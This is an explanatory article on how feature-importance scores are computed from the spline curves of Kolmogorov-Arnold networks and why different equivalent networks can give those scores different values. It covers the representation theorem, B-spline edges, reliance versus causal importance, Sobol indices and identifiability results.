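# Feature importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks: spline-based scores and how far they can be trusted

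## How a Kolmogorov-Arnold network is built from splines

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is an artificial neural network in which each connection applies a learned nonlinear function of one variable and each node only adds its inputs. In the standard feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection multiplies its input by a learned weight, and each node applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed the KAN design in *KAN* (2025; preprint 2024) as an alternative to the MLP, especially for scientific work in which researchers want to understand a model as well as use its predictions.

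Researchers often want to know which input variables, or features, a trained model relies on. In a KAN, each feature enters through its own set of curves. Several groups have computed importance scores from these curves, using the size of their coefficients, the variation in their outputs, the gradient of the prediction, or the rise in error after deleting a feature's curves. A score may reflect the feature itself or only the particular way the network represents its function, depending on what the curves consist of and how the network joins them.

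### The representation theorem

The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold established in the 1950s. Take any continuous function f of n variables, each between 0 and 1. There are then continuous functions of one variable such that

f(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_q g_q( Σ_j ψ_qj(x_j) )

where j runs over the n variables and q runs from 1 to 2n + 1. Each inner function ψ_qj takes a single variable. Their outputs add up to 2n + 1 intermediate numbers, the outer functions g_q transform those numbers, and a last sum gives f. Addition is the only operation that ever combines two variables. Multiplying two positive numbers shows how that can be enough: as *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up paper, points out, xy equals exp(log x + log y).

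The theorem guarantees that the functions exist and are continuous, but not that anyone could learn them from data or interpret them on a plot. Liu and colleagues concede that they can be non-smooth "and even fractal", and Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, note that the constructive proofs typically produce highly irregular ones. In the version of the theorem proved in geoconuk's *MiscMath.Analysis.KolmogorovArnold*, a computer-checked proof, the inner functions are strictly increasing and depend only on n. The same inner functions therefore serve every f, including an f that ignores x_1, so they cannot show which inputs matter. Everything specific to f is in the outer function. A KAN is in a better position because training fits the inner and outer functions together, but the theorem gives no reason to expect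 informative inner curves.

KANs use the formula as a template, but without its guarantee. Liu and colleagues let the number of intermediate sums vary and add more layers, hoping that deeper networks can work with smoother curves. They tested this on the function exp(½[sin(π(x_1² + x_2²)) + sin(π(x_3² + x_4²))]). A three-layer KAN learned smooth curves, while a two-layer KAN with nine hidden units, the theorem's 2n + 1 for n = 4 inputs, learned highly oscillatory curves on some connections. The two-layer network also had higher losses and began to overfit when its curves were made more flexible.

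### One edge function

An edge is a connection, and the edge function is the whole one-variable function on it. Most of the function's flexibility comes from a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. Liu and colleagues usually use cubic pieces.

The construction starts with a grid. Dividing the range from −1 to 1 into five equal intervals gives grid points at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Cubic splines need three extra points beyond each end, at the same spacing. On this extended grid sit eight fixed bumps, B_0 to B_7, which form the B-spline basis. In general G intervals and polynomials of degree k give G + k bumps, here 5 + 3. Each bump rises and falls over four neighboring intervals and is zero everywhere else. The spline is a weighted sum of the bumps:

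spline(x) = c_0 B_0(x) + c_1 B_1(x) + … + c_7 B_7(x)

The eight weights c_0 to c_7 are the spline coefficients. Training changes them and leaves the bumps alone.

Because the bumps are local, only a few coefficients affect the curve at any one point. At x = 0.2, three bumps are above zero, with heights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the curve's value is c_3/6 + 2c_4/3 + c_5/6. At x = 0, halfway between two grid points, four bumps contribute, with heights 1/48, 23/48, 23/48 and 1/48. The heights add up to one at every point between −1 and 1.

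| Coefficients c_0 to c_7 | Curve between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | A flat line at height 2 |
| −1.4, −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 | The straight line y = x |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | One bump, 2/3 high at x = 0.2 and zero to the left of −0.6 |

None of the flat line's coefficients is small, yet the edge outputs the same number whatever the feature's value. Coefficients also differ in how much of the curve they affect. The first bump, B_0, lies mostly outside the grid, so c_0 affects the curve only between −1 and −0.6, and never by more than a sixth of its own size. c_4 affects the curve from −0.6 to 1.

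The grid can also move during training. If the inputs to an edge come to range from −3 to 3, Liu and colleagues stretch the grid to cover that range and refit the coefficients by least squares. They can also switch to a finer grid partway through training by refitting in the same way, which gives the curve more coefficients and makes it more flexible.

The spline is only part of the edge function. Liu and colleagues add a base branch, a fixed smooth function with a weight of its own:

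edge(x) = w_b · SiLU(x) + w_s · spline(x), with SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

SiLU is a common activation function in neural networks, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. The base branch uses it to make training easier. Splines behave locally like cubic polynomials, and stacking layers of them produces polynomials of very high degree, which cause numerical problems, so the base branch gives the network a path less prone to them. In a small test with two features, KANs with a base branch found the right curves within ten optimization steps, while KANs without one had not. Because of the base branch, importance scores based only on spline coefficients do not describe the whole edge. For example, with w_b = 1 and every spline coefficient at zero, the edge's output still rises by exactly 1 as x goes from −1 to 1.

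The weight w_s is redundant in principle, since doubling it has the same effect as doubling every spline coefficient. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but keep w_s to control the overall size of the spline.

### Two layers, and what belongs to each feature

A two-layer KAN has the same form as the theorem, with however many hidden units the designer chooses:

f(x) = Σ_q g_q( Σ_j ψ_qj(x_j) )

Every ψ_qj and g_q is an edge function of the kind just described. The inner function ψ_qj connects feature j to hidden unit q, and the outer function g_q connects hidden unit q to the output.

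A network with three features and two hidden units has six inner functions and two outer ones. Each function has ten parameters (eight spline coefficients, a base weight and a spline weight), so the network has 80. The 20 parameters of ψ_11 and ψ_21 apply only to feature 1, and features 2 and 3 have 20 each. The remaining 20, in g_1 and g_2, can't be assigned to a single feature because all three features pass through those functions. Akazan and Mbingui (2025) write this in matrix form in *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, with a block of first-layer spline weights and a matching column of base weights for each feature.

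The effect of a feature's inner curve on the output depends on the shared outer functions. Liu and colleagues often use the example exp(sin(πx_1) + x_2²), which needs only one hidden unit. Its inner functions are sin(πx_1) and x_2², and its outer function is the exponential. Moving x_1 from 0 to 0.5 always raises its inner curve by 1, but the output rises by about 1.7 when x_2 is 0 and by about 4.7 when x_2 is 1. A plot of the inner curve for x_1 would not show this difference, because the curve is the same in both cases.

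### Training, sparsity and pruning

Every step in a KAN is differentiable, so gradient-based training can fit all the parameters together. Without a sparsity penalty, training tends to use more edges than the problem needs. Liu and colleagues therefore start with a network that is too large and add such a penalty to the prediction loss. They measure the size of an edge by the average absolute value of its output over the training data. The penalty combines the sum of these sizes in each layer with an entropy term that is low when a few edges account for most of that sum. A single setting, λ, scales the whole penalty. After training, pruning deletes any hidden unit whose largest incoming or largest outgoing edge falls below a threshold, by default 0.01.

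The strength of the penalty affects which curves the researcher sees. Liu and colleagues trained a network with five hidden units on the exponential example. With no penalty, all five stayed active, and some looked very similar. At λ = 0.001, two remained active, almost identical except for a minus sign, and at λ = 0.1 only one remained. Without the entropy term, many duplicate functions remained, and an unlucky random seed could leave a larger network than the task required.

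This penalty applies to the outputs of edges, not directly to the coefficients. *CoxKAN* (2024), which adapts KANs to survival analysis (predicting the time until an event such as death), also penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients to favor simpler curves. Two KANs that predict equally well may therefore have coefficients of quite different sizes because their designers chose different penalties.

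### Why Liu and colleagues presented KANs as interpretable

The argument for KANs' interpretability is that each edge is a function of one variable, which a scientist can plot and may recognize as a sine or a parabola. A single weight in an MLP means little by itself. Liu and colleagues provide tools to replace a learned curve with the formula it resembles and then retrain the remaining parameters. On the exponential example, this procedure recovers the original expression.

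The best-known demonstration by Liu and colleagues was about feature importance. It comes from knot theory, where mathematicians describe knots by numerical properties called invariants. A team at DeepMind had trained an MLP to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others, then used attribution methods to find the three that mattered most. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with a single hidden unit and about 200 parameters for the same task. It reached 81.6% test accuracy, against 78% for DeepMind's network of roughly 300,000 parameters. They drew edges with smaller outputs more faintly, and the same three inputs stood out, in their words, "without the need for feature attribution". A second KAN with only those three inputs reached 78.2%.

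The result is good evidence that a KAN's curves can identify the right features, but this network was easy to interpret. It has one hidden unit, so all 17 inner curves feed into the same sum and can be compared directly. With several hidden units, the comparison must also account for the outer functions, and the network can be hard to interpret even when the task is simple. For example, a KAN trained to multiply two numbers learns to use two hidden units and an identity such as xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. *KAN 2.0* notes that this leaves it "unclear what the network is doing", and adds nodes that multiply directly.

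A deeper objection is that KANs and MLPs can be rewritten as each other, which Liu and colleagues themselves called "a reasonable criticism". Schoots and colleagues have since proved that any KAN with piecewise linear edge functions can be converted into an MLP that computes exactly the same function, and that any MLP with ReLU activation can be converted into such a KAN. If the networks are interchangeable in this way, a KAN's readability comes from the form in which it expresses a function, and training may or may not find a readable form.

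*KAN 2.0* also calls the original idea of interpretability "somewhat narrow", because it was almost entirely about extracting formulas. Much of chemistry and biology has no neat formula to extract. Among the things a scientist might want to learn from a KAN, the paper lists important features first, before modular structure and symbolic formulas, and describes them as the coarsest and easiest kind of explanation.

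It is natural to score each feature using its splines. Akazan and Mbingui observe that all the parameters attached to a feature form an "explicit block". They reason that the output varies little with a feature if its splines are nearly flat, and depends strongly on it if they are large or strongly curved. An MLP also has a block for each feature, the first-layer weights that multiply it, but a KAN's block describes complete curves, so it looks more like a record of what the feature does.

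That reasoning is secure only when every inner edge function of feature j is exactly flat, base branch included, because the prediction then cannot depend on x_j. A nearly flat curve can still matter if a steep outer function magnifies it, and a large curve may have no effect if the outer function is flat over the values it receives. Different sets of curves can also produce identical predictions, so the predictions do not determine the contents of the block.

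### Where KANs are in use

In 2026, KANs are mostly used for small scientific and tabular problems. Physicists have been especially active. *Reconstructing Meson Parton Distributions from Mellin Moments with Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites recent KAN work on particle collisions, nuclear binding energies and catalogs of gravitational waves. In medicine, Murthy, Radhakrishnan and Sinha trained KANs on three public collections of Alzheimer's brain scans in *Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging*. Test accuracies ranged from about 82% to 93%, and they traced importance through the networks to map the affected regions. For tabular data, the question is often whether KANs are worth the extra resources they need, and *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compares them with MLPs on this point.

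KANs are slow to train. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with 100 hidden units to 98.2% accuracy in 436 seconds, while an MLP of the same shape reached 97.9% in about 8 seconds. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) replaced the usual MLP blocks in small language models with KAN-style blocks, and the larger versions did no better than the MLPs they replaced. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

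## What it means for a feature to matter

People call a feature important when a trained model relies on it, when it holds information about the outcome that the other features lack, or when changing it in the world would change the outcome. A feature can have one of these properties without the others.

### Reliance, unique information and causal effect

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features. The outcome Y is independent of x_2, and x_1 = Y − x_2, so the model f = x_1 + x_2 predicts Y perfectly. Suppose Y and x_2 are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error.

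Permutation importance is one way to measure the model's reliance on x_2. It is the rise in loss when the values of x_2 are shuffled among the rows of the dataset and the model is left unchanged. A shuffled value x_2′ is independent of the original, so the model's error becomes x_2′ − x_2, and its average square is 2.

Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) measures what information x_2 adds by removing it and fitting a new model. The best prediction from x_1 alone is x_1/2, with an average squared error of 1/2. The loss rises by less than before because the new model adapts to the missing feature.

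Changing x_2 in the world has no effect on Y. The change would move x_1 by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the model's prediction would not change either.

| Measure | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss after shuffling the feature (reliance) | 4 | 2 |
| Rise in loss after refitting without it (unique information) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Effect on Y of changing it in the world | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in loss from using it alone, compared with using no features | 1/2 | 0 |

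By itself, x_2 is useless for predicting Y. It helps only by cancelling the noise in x_1, and statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because typical blood pressure changes with age, a model may need the patient's age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

For any loss L, with E for the average over the data, the two predictive measures are:

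reliance on x_j = E[L(Y, f(x with x_j shuffled))] − E[L(Y, f(x))]

unique information in x_j = E[L(Y, f_−j(x without x_j))] − E[L(Y, f(x))]

Here f_−j is the model refitted without x_j. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) use the ratio of the two losses in the first formula instead of the difference. They call this ratio "model reliance" rather than importance to make clear that it describes one model.

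The choice matters on real data too. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest to predict daily bike rentals from 12 features. Four features, including temperature and season, ranked in the top six under both permutation importance and LOCO, but in different orders.

Neither measure is causal. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant if the distribution of Y stays the same whatever value an intervention gives the feature. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) compares predictive and causal importance using data from FEWS NET, a famine early-warning network. It measures predictive importance with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. The top predictor, the local level of food prices, had no detectable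 causal effect on the probability of a crisis three months later. Drought events were weak predictors but raised that probability by 4.6 percentage points. These effects are estimates, but *FADO* (2026) shows the same mismatch in small constructed systems whose true effects are known.

KAN scores come from a single trained network, so they can directly measure only reliance. Akazan and Mbingui use them to decide which features to keep, but unique information matters more for that decision. Reliance and unique information can differ sharply when features are correlated, since a model may rely heavily on two near-copies even though it could do without either one if it kept the other.

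### Main and total effects

When the inputs are independent, the variance of a model's output splits exactly into a share for each feature and a share for each combination of features. Statisticians call this functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). The shares are Sobol indices, after Ilya Sobol, who introduced them in 1990. The first step is to write the function as a sum:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_j<k f_jk(x_j, x_k) + …

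The constant f_0 is the average output. The term f_j(x_j) = E[f | x_j] − f_0 is the amount by which the average output moves when x_j takes a particular value. The term f_jk(x_j, x_k) = E[f | x_j, x_k] − f_0 − f_j(x_j) − f_k(x_k) is what the pair adds beyond the two separate effects, and larger groups follow the same pattern. Independence makes all these terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to Var(f). Each feature then has two indices:

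main effect S_j = Var(E[f | x_j]) / Var(f)

total effect T_j = E[Var(f | all features except x_j)] / Var(f)

The main effect is the share of the variance due to x_j alone. The total effect adds every interaction that involves x_j. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that if the total effect is close to zero, the feature can be fixed at a default value with little loss. A large gap between the two effects is a sign of strong interactions.

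Suppose x_1 and x_2 are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The function f = x_1 + x_2 has variance 2, and each input contributes half of it, with no interaction. For f = x_1·x_2, the average output with x_1 fixed is x_1 times the mean of x_2, which is zero. The same holds with x_2 fixed, so neither input has a main effect and all the variance comes from the interaction. Each input therefore has a total effect of 1, and the total effects add up to 2 because both include the interaction.

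| Function | Main effects of x_1 and x_2 | Total effects of x_1 and x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| x_1·x_2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| x_1·x_2, if x_2 has mean 1 instead of 0 | 1/2 and 0 | 1 and 1/2 |

The last two rows have the same formula but different indices, so main and total effects depend on the data distribution as well as the function.

Total effects also connect reliance with unique information. Suppose the inputs are independent, the loss is squared error, and the model has learned the true average outcome for every input. Shuffling x_j then raises the loss by 2·T_j·Var(f), and refitting without x_j raises it by T_j·Var(f), so both measures rank the features in the same order. The factor of two arises because resampling a feature compares two random draws of it, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) explains for a closely related measure.

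When the inputs are dependent, the decomposition is no longer unique, and main effects can add up to more than the total variance, as *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes. If x_2 is an exact copy of x_1 and f = x_1 + x_2, the formulas give each input a main effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.

Sobol indices describe a function, whether or not it models the world accurately. They show how much a trained KAN's output depends on each feature. When researchers choose the formula themselves, they can also use its Sobol indices as a known answer to check a score against.

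### Four tests for a score

An input that the model ignores should score zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) include this requirement among their axioms for attribution methods in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and others call it the dummy axiom. A score can meet this requirement and still put all the other features in the wrong order. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as "meaningful sanity checks", but point out that they don't define a correct explanation.

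Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that passing this test is not always desirable. They took expression data for 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. They compared two versions of SHAP. The version that can credit genes the model ignores found more of the 40 than the version that passes the zero test. In a second experiment, with a model of loan defaults, the version that passes the zero test was much better at showing applicants how to lower their predicted risk. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had argued that only the version that passes drops features correctly. Chen and colleagues' view that the right version depends on the use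 fits both of their experiments better. The test is fair for KAN scores because researchers present them as descriptions of what the network has learned.

Haufe and colleagues propose a stricter requirement: a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Permutation importance, SHAP and gradients all fail it because they give credit to suppressors like x_2. But the requirement would also rule out some features that matter. Ewald and colleagues consider two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 exactly when the flips differ. The flips together determine the outcome, but neither is associated with it on its own, so a score that met the requirement would give both flips zero. If the flips and the outcome take the values −1 and 1, the outcome is the product x_1·x_2 again, up to a minus sign.

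The score should also stay the same when someone rewrites the network without changing its predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance. They argue that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and that training may end at any of them depending on the starting point. Gradients satisfy this requirement because they depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backward layer by layer, violate it. In a KAN, doubling w_s and halving every spline coefficient on an edge changes the parameters but not the predictions.

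A score that fails this test partly measures how the network is written. Its ranking may still be right for a particular network, and for some jobs, such as deciding which edges to prune, the way the network is written is what matters. Passing the test does not by itself show that a score is useful, since a score that gave every feature a 1 would pass.

Another test uses data in which researchers have planted the relevant features. Only this one of the four tests compares a score with a known answer, but that answer depends on what "relevant" means. In the suppressor example, x_2 is relevant if the term means having unique information, but not if it means having a causal effect.

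A wrong importance score may also come from the model rather than the scoring method. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. In an experiment by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model explained 99.7% of the variance in test data but contained the term 0.36x_1 − 0.36x_2, where x_1 and x_2 were nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance flagged both features, which was wrong about the data but correct about the model, since the model used them. Haufe and colleagues add that planted data can expose a method's failures but can validate it only partially, because no benchmark covers every realistic situation.

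Finally, scores should repeat when the model is retrained with a different random seed. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of seeds. For a neural network, the overlap between two top-five lists (shared features divided by all features on either list) averaged 0.38, so the lists usually shared two or three features. For boosted trees it was 0.80. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found more stability in a neural network trained on data from elite leagues, with an average rank correlation of 0.909 between seeds. But that figure covers the full ranking, which can be stable even when the top features change. In the freight study, a linear model had the most stable full ranking, while boosted trees had the most stable top five.

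A method can repeat the same inaccurate score in every run, for example by always scoring a suppressor highly. A score that changes between runs is not necessarily wrong, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the range of reliance on a feature across all models that predict nearly as well as the best one.

### General limits of feature attribution

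Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a theorem about this instability in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank two of them in opposite orders, so no single ranking can at once agree with every model, stay the same after retraining, and place every feature above or below every other. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties, which they found cut reversals to below 1%. A ranking from one trained KAN may therefore be accurate for that network but unreliable for the next one trained.

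*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models such as neural networks, some methods of explaining single predictions can do no better than random guessing at telling whether the prediction rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and an average or baseline prediction. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced.

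In a model with one feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f, so you can't tell from the score whether the curve is rising or falling at x. More generally, you can give the score any value you choose by changing the model far from x, without changing it near x.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images. They recommend defining the task first and then querying the model many times with changed inputs.

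This theorem does not apply directly to KAN scores, which summarize a whole dataset and do not divide up individual predictions. The advice about defining the task still applies, because even "faithful to the model" has several meanings. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two inputs is on, and both are on. An explanation that names only x_1 looks perfect if the test is to keep x_1 and remove the other input, but worthless if the test is to remove x_1, because the output stays at 1 in both cases. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that each of three published criteria can rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from another criterion. They argue that the choice of criterion must be justified by how the explanation will be used, and that the use may leave part of the choice open. Feature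 selection leaves less open than most uses, because the selected features are judged by the error of a new model trained on them.

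## How different splines can give the same predictions

The curves of a two-layer KAN are not, in general, what statisticians call identifiable, because the function the network computes does not determine them. In *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025) worked out several ways to change the curves without changing any prediction, and a case in which only simple changes of this kind are possible. (The first author is Wei Liu, not the Ziming Liu who led the original KAN paper.)

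The representation theorem gives an extreme case, because one set of inner functions works for every continuous f. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) notes that the same set works even for discontinuous f. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) lists several earlier models, starting with De Figueiredo's in 1980, that keep the theorem's inner functions fixed and fit only the outer function to data. A score based only on the inner curves of such a model would be the same for every dataset. A KAN does train its inner functions, but to some extent the same inner functions can still serve different targets.

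### Three ways to rewrite a two-layer KAN

A shift adds a constant c_j to each inner function of hidden unit q and subtracts the total inside the outer function g_q:

g_q( Σ_j (ψ_qj(x_j) + c_j) − Σ_j c_j ) = g_q( Σ_j ψ_qj(x_j) )

A change of scale multiplies all the unit's inner functions by a number a, which can be anything except zero, and divides by a inside the outer function:

g_q( (1/a) · Σ_j a·ψ_qj(x_j) ) = g_q( Σ_j ψ_qj(x_j) )

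Each unit can have its own a. The table applies both rewrites to exp(sin(πx_1) + x_2²). All four versions give the same output for every input. For example, they all give e², about 7.39, at x_1 = 0.5 and x_2 = 1.

| Version | Curve for x_1 | Curve for x_2 | Outer function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | sin(πx_1) | x_2² | exp(u) |
| Shifted by 3 | sin(πx_1) + 3 | x_2² | exp(u − 3) |
| Scaled by 10 | 10 sin(πx_1) | 10x_2² | exp(u/10) |
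| Scaled by −1 | −sin(πx_1) | −x_2² | exp(−u) |

Mixing involves two units. If both outer functions simply pass on what they receive, so that g_1(u) = g_2(u) = u, the two units together contribute

Σ_j ψ_1j(x_j) + Σ_j ψ_2j(x_j) = Σ_j (ψ_1j + ψ_2j)(x_j)

Only the sum of a feature's two curves affects the prediction, so any other pair with the same sum gives the same predictions. For example, if the curves for x_1 are 5 sin(πx_1) in one unit and −5 sin(πx_1) in the other, they cancel, and x_1 has no effect on the prediction even though neither curve is flat. The same is true for any two linear outer functions, except that the sum is then weighted by their slopes.

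A KAN built from finite splines can shift and scale its hidden values without changing its predictions at all if its outer edges have no base branch and their grids move with their inputs. With a base branch, scaling by a also requires the outer spline to make up the difference between SiLU(u) and SiLU(u/a), which a fine grid can do closely. Changing the sign requires no approximation on a symmetric grid, because SiLU(−u) = SiLU(u) − u and a spline can reproduce a straight line exactly.

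Ordinary neural networks can also give the same predictions with different weights. In a network with ReLU activation, you can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number without changing the predictions, as Tavory and Feder (2026) point out in *Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons*. A KAN allows more such changes because its outer function is learned and can also adjust to a shift or a change of sign. Reordering the hidden units leaves any KAN's function unchanged too, as *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) observes, but this doesn't affect a score that adds up a feature's curves over all units.

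### Centering removes the shifts but not the scales

One remedy is to require every inner function to average zero over its range and every outer function to average zero over its inputs. This rules out shifts, since adding a nonzero constant c to such a function changes its average to c.

Centering does not determine the scale. If ψ averages zero, so does a·ψ. The outer function's average is also unchanged, because g(u/a) receives inputs a times as large and produces the same outputs. Liu, Chatzi and Lai conclude in their Proposition 2 that centering alone never identifies a KAN, even if you disregard the order of the units. Centering also allows mixing, provided each new curve averages zero.

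With only one feature, the inner and outer functions can vary much more. For example, you can split exp(x) into an inner curve x and an outer function exp(u), or an inner curve exp(x) and an outer function u. In general, you can apply any continuous, strictly monotone function h (one that always rises or always falls) to the inner curve, undo it in the outer function, and then recenter. Pruning can leave a hidden unit with a single active feature, and both the shape and size of that feature's curve are then partly arbitrary.

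### A single hidden unit is nearly unique

With two or more active features, Liu, Chatzi and Lai obtain a positive result, Proposition 3. Suppose two networks, each with a single additive hidden unit, compute the same function. All their curves are continuous, at least two of the first network's inner functions are not constant, and both outer functions are strictly monotone over the values they receive. Then there are constants a ≠ 0 and b_j such that

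new ψ_j = a·ψ_j + b_j, and new g(u) = g( (u − Σ_j b_j)/a )

So the two networks can differ only by shifts and scales. If both also have centered inner functions whose squared sizes add up to one, every shift b_j is zero and the scale a is 1 or −1.

The proof turns on what happens when two curves add. Because the outer functions are strictly monotone, you can invert them, so the second network's sum must equal h(T), where T is the first network's sum and h is some continuous, strictly monotone function. Two values of x_1 with the same ψ_1 produce the same T, and therefore the same new sum. The new curve for x_1 is thus a function A_1 of the old one, and likewise for x_2. Holding the other features fixed and writing u and v for the old curves' values gives

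h(u + v + constant) = A_1(u) + A_2(v) + constant

This is Pexider's equation, whose only continuous solutions are straight lines. So h is a straight line, and each new curve is the old one multiplied by a, plus a constant. If only one inner function varied, v would be fixed, and the equation would put no restriction on h.

The function exp(sin(πx_1) + x_2²) meets the conditions. Every one-unit KAN that computes it with a strictly monotone outer function has inner curves a·sin(πx_1) + b_1 and a·x_2² + b_2. When both features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the variance of the first curve is 5.6 times that of the second, whatever a is. This ratio is therefore a property of the function. This supports comparing the inner curves of one-unit networks, such as the one Ziming Liu's team trained on knots, as long as the outer function is strictly monotone.

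Horowitz and Mammen (2007) proved a similar result in *Rate-optimal estimation for a general class of nonparametric regression models*, more than fifteen years before KANs. Their model is a single additive unit with a learned, increasing outer function.

### With several units, the ambiguity goes further

Proposition 3 compares one-unit networks only with each other. A wider network can compute the same function in other ways, for instance by using two copies of the hidden unit and giving each copy half of the outer function. One copy can also have its sign reversed, much as in the lightly penalized network that Liu, Wang and colleagues trained on the exponential example.

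Multiplication shows that linear outer functions aren't the only source of trouble. When Liu, Wang and colleagues constructed a KAN for xy by hand, they used xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, in which all the inner curves are straight lines. A network they trained on the same task found 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²) instead, so two of its inner curves were parabolas. The straight-line form also belongs to a whole family:

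xy = ( (tx + y/t)² − (tx − y/t)² ) / 4, for any t > 0

At t = 10, the curves for x are 100 times as steep as the curves for y, even though the function is symmetric in x and y. A change of scale can't produce this difference, because it multiplies all of a unit's curves by the same number. Mixing linear units can't produce it either, since both outer functions here are quadratic.

Statisticians met this problem in additive index models, which have the same form as a two-layer KAN but with straight lines for inner functions. In *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, Yuan (2011) argued that these models are hard to interpret because they are not identifiable, and found restrictions that make them so. The version of these restrictions in *Generalised additive and index models with shape constraints* (2014) allows at most one linear and at most one quadratic outer function, among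 other conditions. This rules out multiplication, which needs two quadratic outer functions. *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* (2019) allows several quadratic functions if the directions of the inner sums are at right angles and the quadratic terms have different coefficients. For xy, these conditions select t = 1.

No comparable result exists for KANs with several hidden units and curved inner functions. Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave that case open, because a proof would have to rule out linear relations between the sums inside different units. Most KANs in use have several hidden units, so the positive result does not cover them.

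### Predictions can converge while the curves do not

More data improve the predictions without resolving the ambiguity. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that if the true function has KAN form, and the number of spline pieces grows suitably with the sample size n, the average squared error of the best-fitting KAN shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

(log n / n)^(2r/(2r + 1))

where r is the number of derivatives that the true one-variable functions have. For r = 2 the exponent is 0.8. In simulations with five features, the error fell roughly as n^(−0.86).

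Curves that give the same predictions fit the data equally well. Suppose the best fit at one sample size has inner curves close to the true ones, and the best fit at the next sample size has the same curves upside down, with the outer function reversed to match. If the fits keep alternating like this, the predictions converge to the truth but the inner curves do not converge. The theorem's limits on how large and steep the curves may be don't rule out this counterexample, because turning a curve upside down changes neither its size nor its steepness.

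A change of sign would not affect a score based on absolute or squared sizes. A change of scale could, and the limits may allow one. Increasingly fine splines can approximate a smooth function equally well with a = 1 or a = 1.5, so reducing the prediction error need not make the sizes converge.

For a single unit, normalization solves the problem. Horowitz and Mammen center the inner functions, fix their total squared size, and require the outer function's slope to stay above some positive number. Under these and some milder conditions, the estimated inner curves converge to the true ones at the same rate as the predictions. Someone with a one-unit KAN could therefore normalize it after training and compare the curves.

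### What this means for a score, and what training changes

A score is representation-dependent, and so fails the test of implementation invariance, if rewrites like these can change it. Such a score depends partly on how the network is written, just as the number of digits in a length depends on the unit of measurement. This is true even if the network fits the data perfectly. Scores based on the sizes of the inner curves or their coefficients are representation-dependent unless a normalization removes the freedom to make such rewrites.

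Training reaches some of the equivalent networks far more readily than others, because it starts from particular curves and applies a particular penalty. If it usually reaches one in which important features have large curves, a score that depends on the representation can still be useful.

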